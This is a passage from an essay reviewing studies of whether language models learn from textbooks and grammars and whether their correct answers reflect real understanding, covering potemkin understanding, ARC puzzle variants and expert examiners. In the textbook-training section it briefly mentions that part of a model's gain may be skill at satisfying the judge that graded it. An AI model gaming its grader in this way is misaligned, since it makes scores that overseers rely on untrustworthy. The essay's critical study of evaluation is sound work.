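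Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained a model of four billion parameters to make better use of such materials, then tested it on Kalamang, which they had kept out of the training. With a dictionary, examples and grammar passages, it scored 34.6 when translating into Kalamang. A version trained and tested without the dictionary scored 8.4 points lower. Leaving out the examples instead lowered the score by 7.3 points, and leaving out the grammar lowered it by only 1.5. This comparison may understate the grammar's usefulness, because the model received just two passages for each sentence, and a program chose them by how many letters they shared with it. Matching letters works well for finding examples that contain the same words, but poorly for finding the rule that a sentence needs.

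The strongest evidence that explanations can help comes from *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* by Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025). They disguised French and Latin with ciphers to make languages that no model could have seen. Each cipher replaces every letter with another letter or a pair of letters, but keeps the patterns of the grammar. For example, French *corail* (coral) becomes *coraux* in the plural, and the disguised word's ending changes in the same way, though the word looks nothing like French. Each of the 1,400 test phrases had its own cipher. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the dictionary entries it needed, plus either only the example translations from a short grammar or the relevant part of the grammar with both examples and explanations. They marked nearly any mistake as a failure, including wrong endings.

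When the model reasoned step by step, it translated 0% of plural nouns correctly into the disguised language with the dictionary alone, 15% when the examples were added, and 66% when the explanations were added too. The examples couldn't have supplied most of these answers, because most of the test words didn't appear in the grammar. The gain disappeared as the phrases became harder. The model got 31% of phrases with a masculine adjective right, but only 3% of those with a feminine adjective, which takes an extra step. It failed on every phrase that needed the French rule for making a past participle agree with an earlier object. Across all 14 kinds of phrase, it averaged 0% with the dictionary alone, 1.8% with the examples added, and 9.5% with the explanations too.

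Further training on demonstrations of how to apply such rules raised the last figure to 62.9%, while the score with the dictionary and examples stayed at 1.4%, so the trained model clearly depended on the explanations. But the demonstrations covered only disguised French, and the model still got almost nothing right on disguised Latin. It may have learned only where to look in a grammar similar to that of French, rather than how to use grammars in general.

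Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reasoning over Grammar* that models can follow a grammar rule once shown where it applies, but are bad at working out where it applies themselves. They gave models grammar rules for Xibe, spoken in north-west China, and Chintang, spoken in Nepal, either as a list or as part of a step-by-step analysis of the sentence to translate. For Chintang, the analysis raised one model's average score from a model judge by 23 points out of 100, and most of the other models also improved. Some of the gain may come from extra information, because the analyses also showed which words belong together and the lists did not. When the researchers trained models to write the analyses themselves, the models learned the format but often got the content wrong.

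*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested how well models translate between invented formal languages when given the complete grammar. Accuracy dropped markedly as the grammars and sentences grew longer, and the models often picked the wrong word, made one up or left one untranslated.

Models can learn something from explanations, even in a language they have never seen, but the ones in these experiments didn't learn much. Marmonier, Šnajdr and Pei all used fairly small models. Nobody appears to have repeated the split-book experiment with a leading model of late 2026, so we don't know how much of the weakness remains.

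### A study of 158 mathematics textbooks

The most complete set of controls comes from mathematics. Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, collected 5,183 proof problems from 158 university and competition textbooks. They removed the exercises and their solutions from each book but kept the definitions, explanations and proofs of general results. The books average 208,000 tokens, too long to give the model at once, so the model used a tool to view the table of contents, search for a keyword or open a section. A model judge compared each proof with a reference solution eight times, and the proof passed only if none of the eight reviews found an error.

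The researchers trained a model with 35 billion parameters on 4,557 problems from 132 of the books. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. The test had 626 other problems. Some came from books used in training, some from new books, and 266 from books on probability and statistics, a subject they had left out of the training.

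Some of the gain from a book may come from learning what its exercises mean. One problem was to prove that restriction and contraction, two operations on a matroid, can be interchanged. (Matroids generalise the idea of independence in linear algebra.) The trained model first concluded that the statement was false, because the two sides seemed to involve different sets. It then looked up the section and found that the book's notation for contraction lists the elements to keep, whereas the model had been reading it as the elements to remove. After correcting this, it finished the proof using two formulas from the same section. A mathematician who had never opened the book might have been stuck at the same place.

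Kong and colleagues tested the model before and after training under five conditions.

| What the model could consult | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The book the problem came from | 51.5% | 79.5% |
| No book | 55.7% | 71.7% |
| Another book on the same subject | 49.6% | 75.2% |
| The right book without the source section and the four sections on each side | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| The right book without nine other sections | 53.0% | 79.8% |

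Before training, the book made the model worse. After training it helped, but the trained model could solve 71.7% of the problems with no book at all. Anyone who saw only the rise from 51.5% to 79.5% might credit all 28.0 points to better learning from textbooks. The no-book scores show how much of the rise has another source:

score with the book = score without it + gain from the book

Before training: 51.5 = 55.7 − 4.2

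After training: 79.5 = 71.7 + 7.8

Improvement: 28.0 = 16.0 + 12.0

The model therefore gained 16.0 points from becoming better at proofs in general, as would be expected after thousands of practice problems. Some of that gain may also be skill at satisfying this particular judge, which marked both the training and the test. The other 12.0 points come from the change in the book's effect on the model's score, which went from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 7.8.

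Not all of these 12.0 points come from learning from the book, because 4.2 of them only reverse the harm the book did at first. That harm probably came from the tool rather than the reading. The untrained model's score rose from 55.7% to 62.2% when a search program picked out relevant sections for it. So it could already gain 6.5 points from a textbook if something else found the right pages, but it couldn't reliably find them itself. Training seems to have taught it mainly how to look things up, which is a useful part of studying but less than the phrase "self-learning" suggests.

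With another book on the same subject, the trained model kept 3.5 points of its 7.8-point gain, so a little under half of the benefit didn't depend on having the right book. When the source section and its neighbours were cut from the right book, 2.9 points of the gain remained. Cutting nine sections from elsewhere didn't lower the score, so the loss wasn't simply the result of removing text. The exact shares are uncertain because these are differences of a few points on 626 problems, but the pattern suggests that the model got some general help from textbooks on the subject and rather more from the pages each problem belonged to.

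The improvement doesn't seem to come from remembering the training books. On probability and statistics, which the training had left out, the score with the book rose from 56.8% to 86.7%. But unlike Aycock and colleagues, Kong and colleagues didn't separate the explanations from the examples. The source section may have helped because the model understood an idea in it, applied a formula from it, or adapted a proof. Kong and colleagues treat the results as evidence of a general strategy for learning, but it would be safer to call it a strategy for finding and using relevant text.

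### Why the model stopped opening the book

The researchers also trained a version of the model using only a reward for correct proofs. Its score with the book available rose from 51.5% to 74.9%. The share of attempts in which it used the tool fell from 36.9% to 6.7%, and the average number of calls fell from 1.5 to 0.3.

Kong and colleagues suggest that the model needed the book less as it got better at solving problems unaided. The training method probably reduced its use of the book further. It compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces what the better ones did. At the start, having the book and the tool lowered the model's score, so attempts that used them probably failed more often. Training would then discourage the model from opening the book before it had learned to use it well.

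To prevent this, the researchers gave an extra reward to correct attempts that had used the book, large at first and smaller later. With this reward, the model used the tool in 79.9% of attempts and scored 77.0%. They also had a frozen copy of the original model review each call, so that training gave less credit to wasteful calls. With both measures, the model used the tool less often, in 58.4% of attempts, but scored higher, at 79.5%, so more reading helped only up to a point.

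The version with the single incentive scored 74.9% with the book available, but it opened the book in only about one attempt in fifteen. Even if the book had made the difference between a wrong and a right answer in all of those attempts, it would have added no more than 6.7 points, so the test was effectively closed-book. Any open-book score could mislead in this way, so examiners should publish how often a model opened the book along with its score. Frequent use doesn't prove that the book helped, however, since Opus and Gemini opened their books in nearly every run and gained almost nothing.

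### What result would settle the question

For each test, the examiner first has to check that the model has something to learn from the text, so its score without the text should be close to what guessing would give. CL-bench comes close to meeting this condition, but the mathematics textbooks don't, because a model that already solves 71.7% of the problems can use the book to improve on less than 30% of them.

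The next step is to give the model the explanations without the worked examples. Both versions should include the same list of terms and notation, so that vocabulary can't account for the result as it did with Kalamang. The questions should require combining rules in ways that none of the examples shows. Suppose the model does well with the explanations alone. If it then does badly when the examiner removes the relevant explanation, but not when the examiner removes the same amount of other text, it is using what that explanation states.

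The examiner can check this further by changing a rule. In the invented inheritance law described earlier, changing "a tenth" to "a fifth" should raise each payment from 30,000 to 60,000, and everything that doesn't depend on the fraction should stay the same. Changing who inherits is a harder test, because the model has to work out new consequences, not just substitute a number. A model that keeps giving the old answer is relying on something other than the revised text.

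The test also has to be large enough. If two versions of a text lead to different results on one question in ten, an examiner needs nearly 900 questions for a good chance of detecting a three-point difference between them. A hundred translated sentences are enough to show that a dictionary matters, but too few to show whether a paragraph of grammar adds a point or two. If the text is new and the score without it is near zero, the differences should be much larger, and a few dozen questions may be enough.

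A model that passes all these checks has shown that it can learn from explanations in that text and apply them to new cases. If it fails with the explanations alone but succeeds with the examples, it has shown that it can copy a pattern. If it does nearly as well without the text, the examiner has learned almost nothing about its ability to learn by reading and needs a different book.

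## Do good answers to some questions show a grasp of the whole subject?

A model that passes every check on one chapter has still answered only the questions the examiner happened to ask. No examiner can ask about everything in a subject, so the examiner has to judge from a few dozen answers how the model would do on the rest.

Statistics helps with part of this. Suppose an examiner draws n questions at random from a large pool and a model answers all of them correctly. If the model's error rate on the whole pool is p, its chance of a perfect paper is (1 − p)ⁿ. The examiner can be 95% confident that p lies below the value that solves

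(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the solution is close to 3/n. After 67 perfect answers, the model may still get up to about 4.5% of the pool wrong. To bring this limit down to 1%, the examiner needs about 300 perfect answers.

The remaining errors may all be on one topic. If 4% of the physics questions in a pool are about entropy, a random draw of 67 will include none of them 6.5% of the time, and a model with no knowledge of entropy could then get full marks.

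The limit also applies only to questions that the examiner could have drawn from the same pool in the same way, and nobody has a pool that covers the whole of physics. A perfect score on a random sample of textbook exercises is good evidence about the other exercises in the book, but it sets no limit on errors in kinds of questions the book doesn't contain. If the pool holds only questions about definitions, a model could answer ten thousand of them correctly and still fail every time it had to apply a definition.

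A few well-chosen problems are often enough to convince teachers that a child understands fractions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this inference works for people and when it would fail for a machine.

### Keystone sets

People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so an examiner needs to read only one haiku to find it.

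Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each item in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations people might have, and F_l is the set language models might have.

A keystone set S is a smallest set of items that only a person with the correct interpretation, f*, would label entirely correctly. In symbols, if f belongs to F_h, the set of human interpretations, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*. A model has potemkin understanding if it labels every item in a keystone set correctly but its interpretation still differs from f*. Each item it gets wrong is called a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

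The rule for leap years is a small example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. Suppose people misread this rule in only two ways, and an examiner can ask about three years.

| Interpretation | 1900 | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human misreading: every fourth year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human misreading: every fourth year, but never a century year | No | No | Yes |
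| A model's misreading | No | Yes | No |

People who forget the exception for century years will wrongly call 1900 a leap year, and those who forget that years divisible by 400 are exempt from it will get 2000 wrong. The two questions together form a keystone set. An examiner testing people would leave out 2024 because everyone gets it right. But most explanations of the rule mention 1900 and 2000, so a model could have learned both answers without connecting them to ordinary years, and it would pass the exam even though it would get 2024 wrong.

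Three yes-or-no questions allow eight patterns of answers. In this example, people's answers follow only three of these patterns, so two questions are enough. If a model's answers could follow any of the eight, as those of a machine like Block's table of stored replies could, the examiner would have to ask all three questions. For a subject with a million possible questions and no limit on how a model might misread them, the examiner would have to ask every one or go back to random samples and the 3/n limit.

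Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that an examination written for people is valid for models if models misread the subject in the same ways people do (F_l = F_h). This condition is stricter than it needs to be. The examination would still be valid if models had fewer misreadings than people, or a few strange ones of their own, as long as the keystone questions detected them all. Only experiments can show whether models have misreadings that questions written for people fail to detect.

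### Models that could define a concept but not use it

In their first experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as a sign of understanding, since we normally assume that a person who can clearly define a haiku knows what one is. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time.

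The researchers then had each model use the concepts it had defined correctly. Each model had to classify examples, generate new ones under constraints (such as including dialogue and the word "gravity" in a piece about friendship), and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

The classification figure is twice the error rate. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50% errors, and the researchers wanted 1 to mean "no better than guessing". The models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. The other two figures are ordinary error rates, so the models got 40% of those tasks wrong.

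In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but failed to produce a rhyme when it had to write in that scheme. When asked, it recognised that its words didn't rhyme. We would be puzzled by a person who did this.

Other failures are less puzzling. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to construct a game, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when writing examples of psychological biases. One type of game task gave the probability with which a player should choose an action in equilibrium, and the model had to find payoffs that produce it. For the tram line described earlier, this would mean finding prices that make the company check 30% of the time, such as a ticket at 3 and a fine of 10. Someone who understands equilibrium could still get the algebra wrong. Game theory also accounted for 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall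 editing rate mostly reflects that one subject.

The labels for psychological biases are open to question too. Three psychologists read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and voted on whether each post showed a particular bias. Models disagreed with the majority in 31 to 41% of cases. Some disagreements were probably mistakes by the models, but others may have been reasonable judgements about ambiguous posts.

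Perhaps giving a definition was too weak a test, since we might also want to see a student apply a formula a few times before believing they understood it. To check this, the researchers selected cases in which a model had given the right definition and also classified several examples correctly. In those cases, the models did only modestly better on ten further examples.

A more serious problem is that no people took the test. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't use. Its author still guesses that people would make fewer mistakes than the models did, which seems right for haiku. It's less obvious for anacoluthon, a sudden break in the grammar of a sentence, or for some of the more obscure biases. (The post also halves all three failure rates to undo the doubling, although the researchers had doubled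 only one of them.)

The experiment therefore shows that models from 2024 and early 2025 often couldn't use concepts they could define. But the definition of potemkin understanding requires mistakes that no human would make, and the experiment doesn't establish how many of the models' mistakes were of that kind.

### When a model disagrees with itself

A model that fails to use a concept might have a wrong but consistent idea of it, or no settled idea. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate conversation whether each of its items fitted the concept. A model with a wrong but consistent idea of slant rhyme would accept its own bad examples.

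Models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average (0.22 after doubling). GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases, while o3-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, did so in 1.5%. These contradictions are a problem for the formal framework, which gives each model a single function f that always labels the same item the same way. If a model's answer depends on the conversation, the model doesn't have one interpretation that an examiner could discover.

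The second experiment was automated and needed no expert labels. When a model answered an MMLU question correctly, it had to write five related questions and answer them. It also had to write a version of each answer with a subtle error. Later it graded all the answers without being told that they were its own. An answer counted as a potemkin if the model rejected one it had meant to be correct or accepted one it had deliberately made wrong.

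In one example, Claude correctly said that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, and answered that the two people are third cousins. This answer is right, because the ancestors they share are one generation further back, but Claude later marked it as incorrect.

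The overall rate, again doubled, was 0.62, so the models' marking was wrong about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues describe this as a lower bound on potemkins, because a model may also fail to notice its own wrong answers. It is better described as a lower bound on mistakes, since some could be slips and others could come from badly worded questions. A model might also fail to put a real error into the version that was supposed to be wrong, and then be marked wrong for correctly accepting it. The procedure can find many contradictions with little effort, but somebody still has to read them to find out what caused them.

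### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun the tests of the 32 concepts on the models of 2026. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) comes closest, applying the idea to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

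Beger and colleagues gave five models 400 public ARC puzzles in the usual form, then set five further tasks on each puzzle. The model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89% of the puzzles in the usual form. The five models passed all five further tasks on only 21 to 58% of the puzzles.

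As with GDP.pdf, part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five independent tasks 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time. All the models did better than this kind of calculation predicts, by 7 to 19 points, because a model that can do one task with a puzzle is more likely to do the others. The usual score is still a poor guide to how often a model passes all five tasks. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer puzzles than MiniMax M2.5 in the usual form, 63.4% against 72.9%, but passed all five tasks nearly twice as often.

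These results reverse the pattern in the earlier study, where models stated the rule easily but had trouble using it. In this study, writing the rule as a program was among the hardest tasks, even though models could often apply the rule to a new grid. The program was a stricter test because it had to work on many more grids than the other answers. But the most likely explanation is that thousands of web pages define a haiku, whereas a model has to work out the rule of a puzzle. Definitions are probably the worst keystone an examiner of language models could choose, because they are the easiest answers to memorise.

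Beger and colleagues also tested whether setting different tasks exposes more failures than repeating one task. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. Setting five different tasks once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and setting one task five times did so in 20.2%. Without the task of inventing a pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. So most of the failures came from unreliability, and there is little sign here of a special gap between describing a rule and using it. In two runs of the full test, GPT-5.4 passed 185 and 188 puzzles, but it passed only 146 of them both times.

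In the study, when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21.1% of the time. Low agreement is expected here, because a correct program should nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The models did contradict themselves, but this percentage doesn't measure how often.

Other 2026 studies found similar gaps, mostly in older or smaller models. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini played a market game in which sellers compete over location. It described a correct strategy about 30% of the time but carried one out only once in 135 attempts. In one of five conditions, GPT-5-mini described and carried out correct strategies equally often (25.9% each), but in about 15% of attempts in that condition it described the right strategy and played a wrong one.

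*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, couldn't reliably check whether every number in a long list was positive, even when told to read from left to right and stop at the first exception. The instructions helped with short lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew. The model arguably understood what "all positive" means, but it had no dependable way to carry out the check. A tired person checking ten thousand numbers might also do poorly.

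Newer models can't always be trusted even with definitions. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping words. All five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were better at rejecting false definitions than at accepting real ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Most models looked for faults or made them up. A model that rejects nearly everything will catch the false definitions without knowing the subject, so an examiner has to include correct statements as well.

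### Ten versions of the same puzzle

A single question can't show whether a model has found the right rule or a different one that happens to give the same answer. Suppose the rule in a grid puzzle is that whatever is inside a box turns green. A model that turns the smallest object green will be right whenever the smallest object is the one in the box. Testing the model on ten different grids would probably expose the mistake.

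Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built 1,600 new ARC-style puzzles, 100 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", "order" and "count". Each puzzle had a program that could generate as many grids as needed. Models saw three worked examples and then had to solve ten new grids, and a grid counted as solved only if every cell was correct. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%.

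We can compare these figures with two simple predictions. If the model had a 63.48% chance of solving each grid, independent of the others, it would solve all ten grids in about 1% of the puzzles (0.6348¹⁰). If it understood each puzzle either completely or not at all, it would solve all ten grids in 63.48% of the puzzles and none in the rest.

| | At least one grid right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
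| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.21% | 23.17% |
| Independent errors | Over 99.9% | 1.1% |
| Complete grasp or none | 63.48% | 63.48% |

The truth lies between the two. The model solved all ten grids about twenty times as often as independent errors would predict, so its successes aren't just luck. But in 70% of the puzzles, it got some grids right and others wrong, which a test with one grid per puzzle would not reveal. If the model gets a randomly chosen grid right, the chance that it gets all ten right for that puzzle is only 23.17/63.48, or 36.5%.

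Some of the mixed results must be slips, since one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Others probably come from rules that are nearly right, like the one about the smallest object. Bad puzzles are a less likely cause. The researchers checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Together, the models solved all ten grids for 68.88% of the puzzles, a far larger share than any model managed alone.

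Mondorf and colleagues also trained a tiny network of 18 million parameters on the puzzles. It solved all ten grids in only 2% of the puzzles when given three examples of each, but in 58.3% when given 24, well ahead of every large model. So consistency may depend partly on how many examples a system gets. Consistency also isn't sufficient for understanding, because this network learned a separate code for each of the 1,600 puzzles and would need more training to attempt a new one.

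A comparison of Qwen's internal activity across puzzles also gives some evidence about whether the large model treats "inside and outside" as one idea. At the layer where the pattern was clearest, two puzzles that used the same operation, such as recolouring, produced more similar activity than two that used different operations 73.4% of the time. For puzzles that shared a concept, the figure was 64.5%, and chance would give 50%. The model apparently groups puzzles more by operation than by concept. As with the orbit models, nobody checked whether changing this activity would change the answers.

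All the large models in this study have publicly available parameters, and the leading commercial models may be more consistent. But GPT-5.4 was also inconsistent in Beger and colleagues' study. When they gave it ten versions of the further tasks on the 20 puzzles it had passed, it failed at least one version for 15 of those puzzles.

### Questions that go deeper

A set of questions may also cover a subject broadly but not deeply. *DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) describes an automatic examiner that follows up on a model's answers. It starts with a general topic such as influenza, finds a fact in Wikipedia, and turns it into a question. If the model answers correctly and mentions drugs that block an enzyme in the virus, the next question may be about those drugs. Deeper questions use facts from more specialised sources. The examiner asks 30 questions at each depth so that the results don't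 depend on one or two answers.

Sheppert tested five unnamed commercial models on medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing. The ranges below cover every combination of model and subject that reached each level.

| Level of question | Source of the facts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | Wikipedia summaries | 92–100% |
| Textbook | Detailed Wikipedia articles | 52–84% |
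| Professional | Guidelines and other professional sources | 17–77% |

Scores at one level can be a poor guide to scores at the next. In medicine, two of the models did about equally well on common knowledge (100% and 99%) and on textbook questions (76% and 77%). On professional questions, one scored 77% and the other 20%, a difference that a hospital would have missed if it had compared them with a textbook examination. Even a perfect score on 30 questions leaves a 95% range of 88 to 100%, but a gap of 57 points is much too large to be luck.

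Sheppert also combines the accuracies into a score for how deep each model can go. These scores are hard to use because some are higher than the formula allows. The first of the two medical models has a score of 7.55, but the formula can't give much more than 6 from its accuracies.

The falling accuracy isn't a sign of potemkin understanding. Most people also know less about a subject as the questions get more specialised. A medical student knows less virology than a professor of virology, but that doesn't make the student's understanding an illusion. All the questions ask for facts, in forms such as "Which" or "Name the", so they test how much a model knows rather than whether it can explain or apply what it knows. In Barman and colleagues' terms, they are all what-questions. The marking is also imperfect. When three different models judged a sample of 100 answers, all three agreed on only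 77.

Sheppert's method could test understanding better if its follow-ups were "why" questions or questions about what would change under different conditions, but the answers would be much harder to check automatically.

### How uneven are human experts?

Defenders of the models can reply that people also know some things well and related things badly, and that we don't usually deny that they understand their subject. In *Do Economists Recognize an Opportunity Cost When They See One?*, for example, Ferraro and Taylor (2005) gave 199 professional economists an introductory textbook question about opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that someone gives up. Only 21.6% chose the expected answer. Ferraro and Taylor suspected that graduate courses teach mathematics and technique at the expense of economic reasoning.

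By the logic of keystone sets, this looks like potemkin understanding in people, because these economists had passed years of economics examinations and then failed a beginner's question. But *Do Economists Recognize an Opportunity Cost When They See One?* (Potter and Sanders, 2012), a reply with the same main title, argued that every answer was defensible. For example, suppose you have a free theatre ticket, and your best alternative is a football match that costs 30 and is worth 45 to you. By the usual method, the opportunity cost of going to the theatre is 15, the net benefit of the match. Someone who counts the whole value of the match as the cost, and the 30 saved as a separate benefit, will say 45, but both people can make the same sensible decision about where to go.

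So the economists may have understood the concept and disagreed about a convention. The same could explain some of the models' "wrong" answers about psychological biases. Before an examiner concludes that a person or machine has a concept wrong, it's worth checking that competent people agree on the answer.

People are also unreliable on ARC puzzles. In a collection of human attempts, Beger and colleagues found at least one incorrect answer for 374 of the 400 public puzzles, with more than eight on average. They used these answers to test whether models could recognise a mistake, which gives some indirect evidence about whether models and people misread things in similar ways. On 50 newly made puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the wrong solutions that people had made, but none of the 64 from deliberately damaged programs. Human mistakes were the hardest for all five models to spot.

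One explanation is that the models were prone to the same misreadings. Another is that the researchers knew where mistakes were likely, since they had designed some of the errors themselves. Either way, models and people may well share many misreadings, though models also have others of their own.

The reply that experts are uneven has some force against anyone who expects perfection, but it doesn't justify relying on a short examination. If people who can define a concept often can't use it, then a correct definition doesn't show that a person understands the concept either, and examiners should test both people and models more thoroughly. The dispute depends on whether models are more uneven than people, or uneven in different places. None of these studies measured people and models on the same concepts after both had passed the same examination.

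### What would settle the question

A good experiment would give students and current models an examination that teachers already trust. The researchers would then ask those who passed different kinds of questions about the same concepts. If 10% of the students' answers and 20% of the models' answers to these questions were wrong, about 200 answers from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. In practice, the researchers would need more answers, because answers about the same concept tend to be right or wrong together.

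The researchers should also ask each question several times and in several versions to learn what sort of mistakes the models make. A mistake that usually disappears when they ask again is a slip. One that persists and fits a misreading common among students is an ordinary misunderstanding, which a better examination for people would also catch. The evidence for potemkin understanding would be mistakes that persist across versions, fit no misreading that students have, and come from models that passed the original examination.

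If such mistakes are rare, a short examination that works for students would also work for models, apart from the problem of memorised answers. If they are common, an examiner couldn't infer one ability from another and would have to test each separately. To show an error rate below 1% on defining, classifying, generating and editing for each of 32 concepts, a model would have to answer about 300 questions, all correctly, for each of the 128 combinations, or 38,400 in total. A model could sit an examination that long, though no student could, but writing and marking the questions would be hard. Programs can already do both for coloured grids, but most subjects would need experts.

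## Can expert examiners recognise understanding?

An examination set and marked by experts is only as good as their ability to distinguish answers based on understanding from answers that merely sound right. Harry Collins, a sociologist who studies scientists, tested that ability in about 2006 by answering questions on a science he couldn't practise.

Collins, a sociologist, had since 1972 followed the physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. For about ten years from the mid-1990s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including other sociologists. He could discuss their work over lunch, but he couldn't do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help to build a detector. Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes how one of the physicists asked him and another specialist seven technical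 questions. Nine more specialists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven couldn't tell which set was his, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

This was close to a Feigenbaum Test with a sociologist in the machine's place, but it was small. All nine judges read the same seven pairs of answers, so they saw only one sample of what Collins knew, and none could ask follow-up questions.

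### Understanding a science without being able to do it

Collins calls what he had interactional expertise, which is the ability to make reasonable technical judgements in a field after talking with its specialists for long enough. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* compares it to fluency in the physicists' language. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work. A manager of a technical project often has only interactional expertise. Collins and his colleagues have also tested the idea on other groups. For example, blind people pretending to be sighted do much better under questioning than sighted people pretending to be blind, because blind people spend their lives talking with the sighted.

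Conversation may be a poor test of whether a candidate can do the work. An examiner who wants to know whether someone can calculate has to set a calculation. But Collins denies that he fooled anyone and says the judges saw real understanding. He is probably right by De Regt's standard, which requires scientists to recognise a theory's consequences without exact calculation.

A question from a second test, in 2015, shows how much a person can learn from conversation. It asked how ten times more laser power would affect a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. Light arrives as separate photons, and random variation in their number matters less when there are more of them. At high frequencies, where this variation is the main source of noise, the noise falls by a factor of √10, or about three. But photons also push on the mirrors, and the random part of that push grows by the same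 factor, which makes the detector less sensitive at low frequencies. Someone could learn about these two opposing effects from conversation without being able to derive the square root.

For this second test, Collins also asked other people to answer the eight questions and several groups to mark the answers. Each answer could earn one to four points, so the maximum total was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists |
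|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists gave their colleagues ten more points than they gave the social scientists. Markers who were social scientists with no background in the subject gave both groups the same score, so they could not tell an expert from an outsider. Two physicists from other specialities also marked the answers. One gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and everyone else 18 or 19, while the other gave every group between 17 and 19. The groups were tiny, but the pattern suggests that an examiner needs to know the particular field, and that a degree in the general subject isn't enough.

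An examiner from the right field can still misjudge answers if their knowledge is out of date. Collins thought the physicists had all answered wrongly when asked why a detector might be built underground. He believed the main problem was wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, when he saw the physicists constantly. They had since decided that small ripples in the ground matter more.

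### Collins on language models

Although Collins had learned so much through talk, he doubts that language models could learn a science in the same way, because they learn from written text. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) describes what happened when he asked ChatGPT who he was. It listed six books as his, but one had the wrong title and date, one didn't seem to exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people. The false entries were as fluent as the true ones. His explanation is that people learn the difference between truth and lies as small children, in a family, whereas developers correct a model after it has learned to talk.

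Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, add that scientists settle what to take seriously mostly in speech, within small groups that trust one another. Collins's best example is a 1996 paper by the physicist Joe Weber, which claimed that bursts of gamma rays coincided with gravitational waves. Collins asked around and found that only he had read it. Weber's reputation had fallen so low that specialists ignored the paper, although nothing in the text gave them a reason to. The screening software of the physicists' preprint server still accepted it in 2015. A model that has only the written record could easily make the same mistake.

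This is a good argument about one kind of knowledge, but Collins and Thorne go further. They hold that models fail on any kind of question that nobody has written about, and that "the intelligence is in the humans".

Their main evidence is a variation on the Monty Hall problem. A car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat. Switching to box B wins the car two times in three, because the first choice was wrong two times in three. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 models recommended switching. All ten people raised the possibility that a survivor would prefer a goat, which gives milk and needs no petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which contains a goat two times in three.

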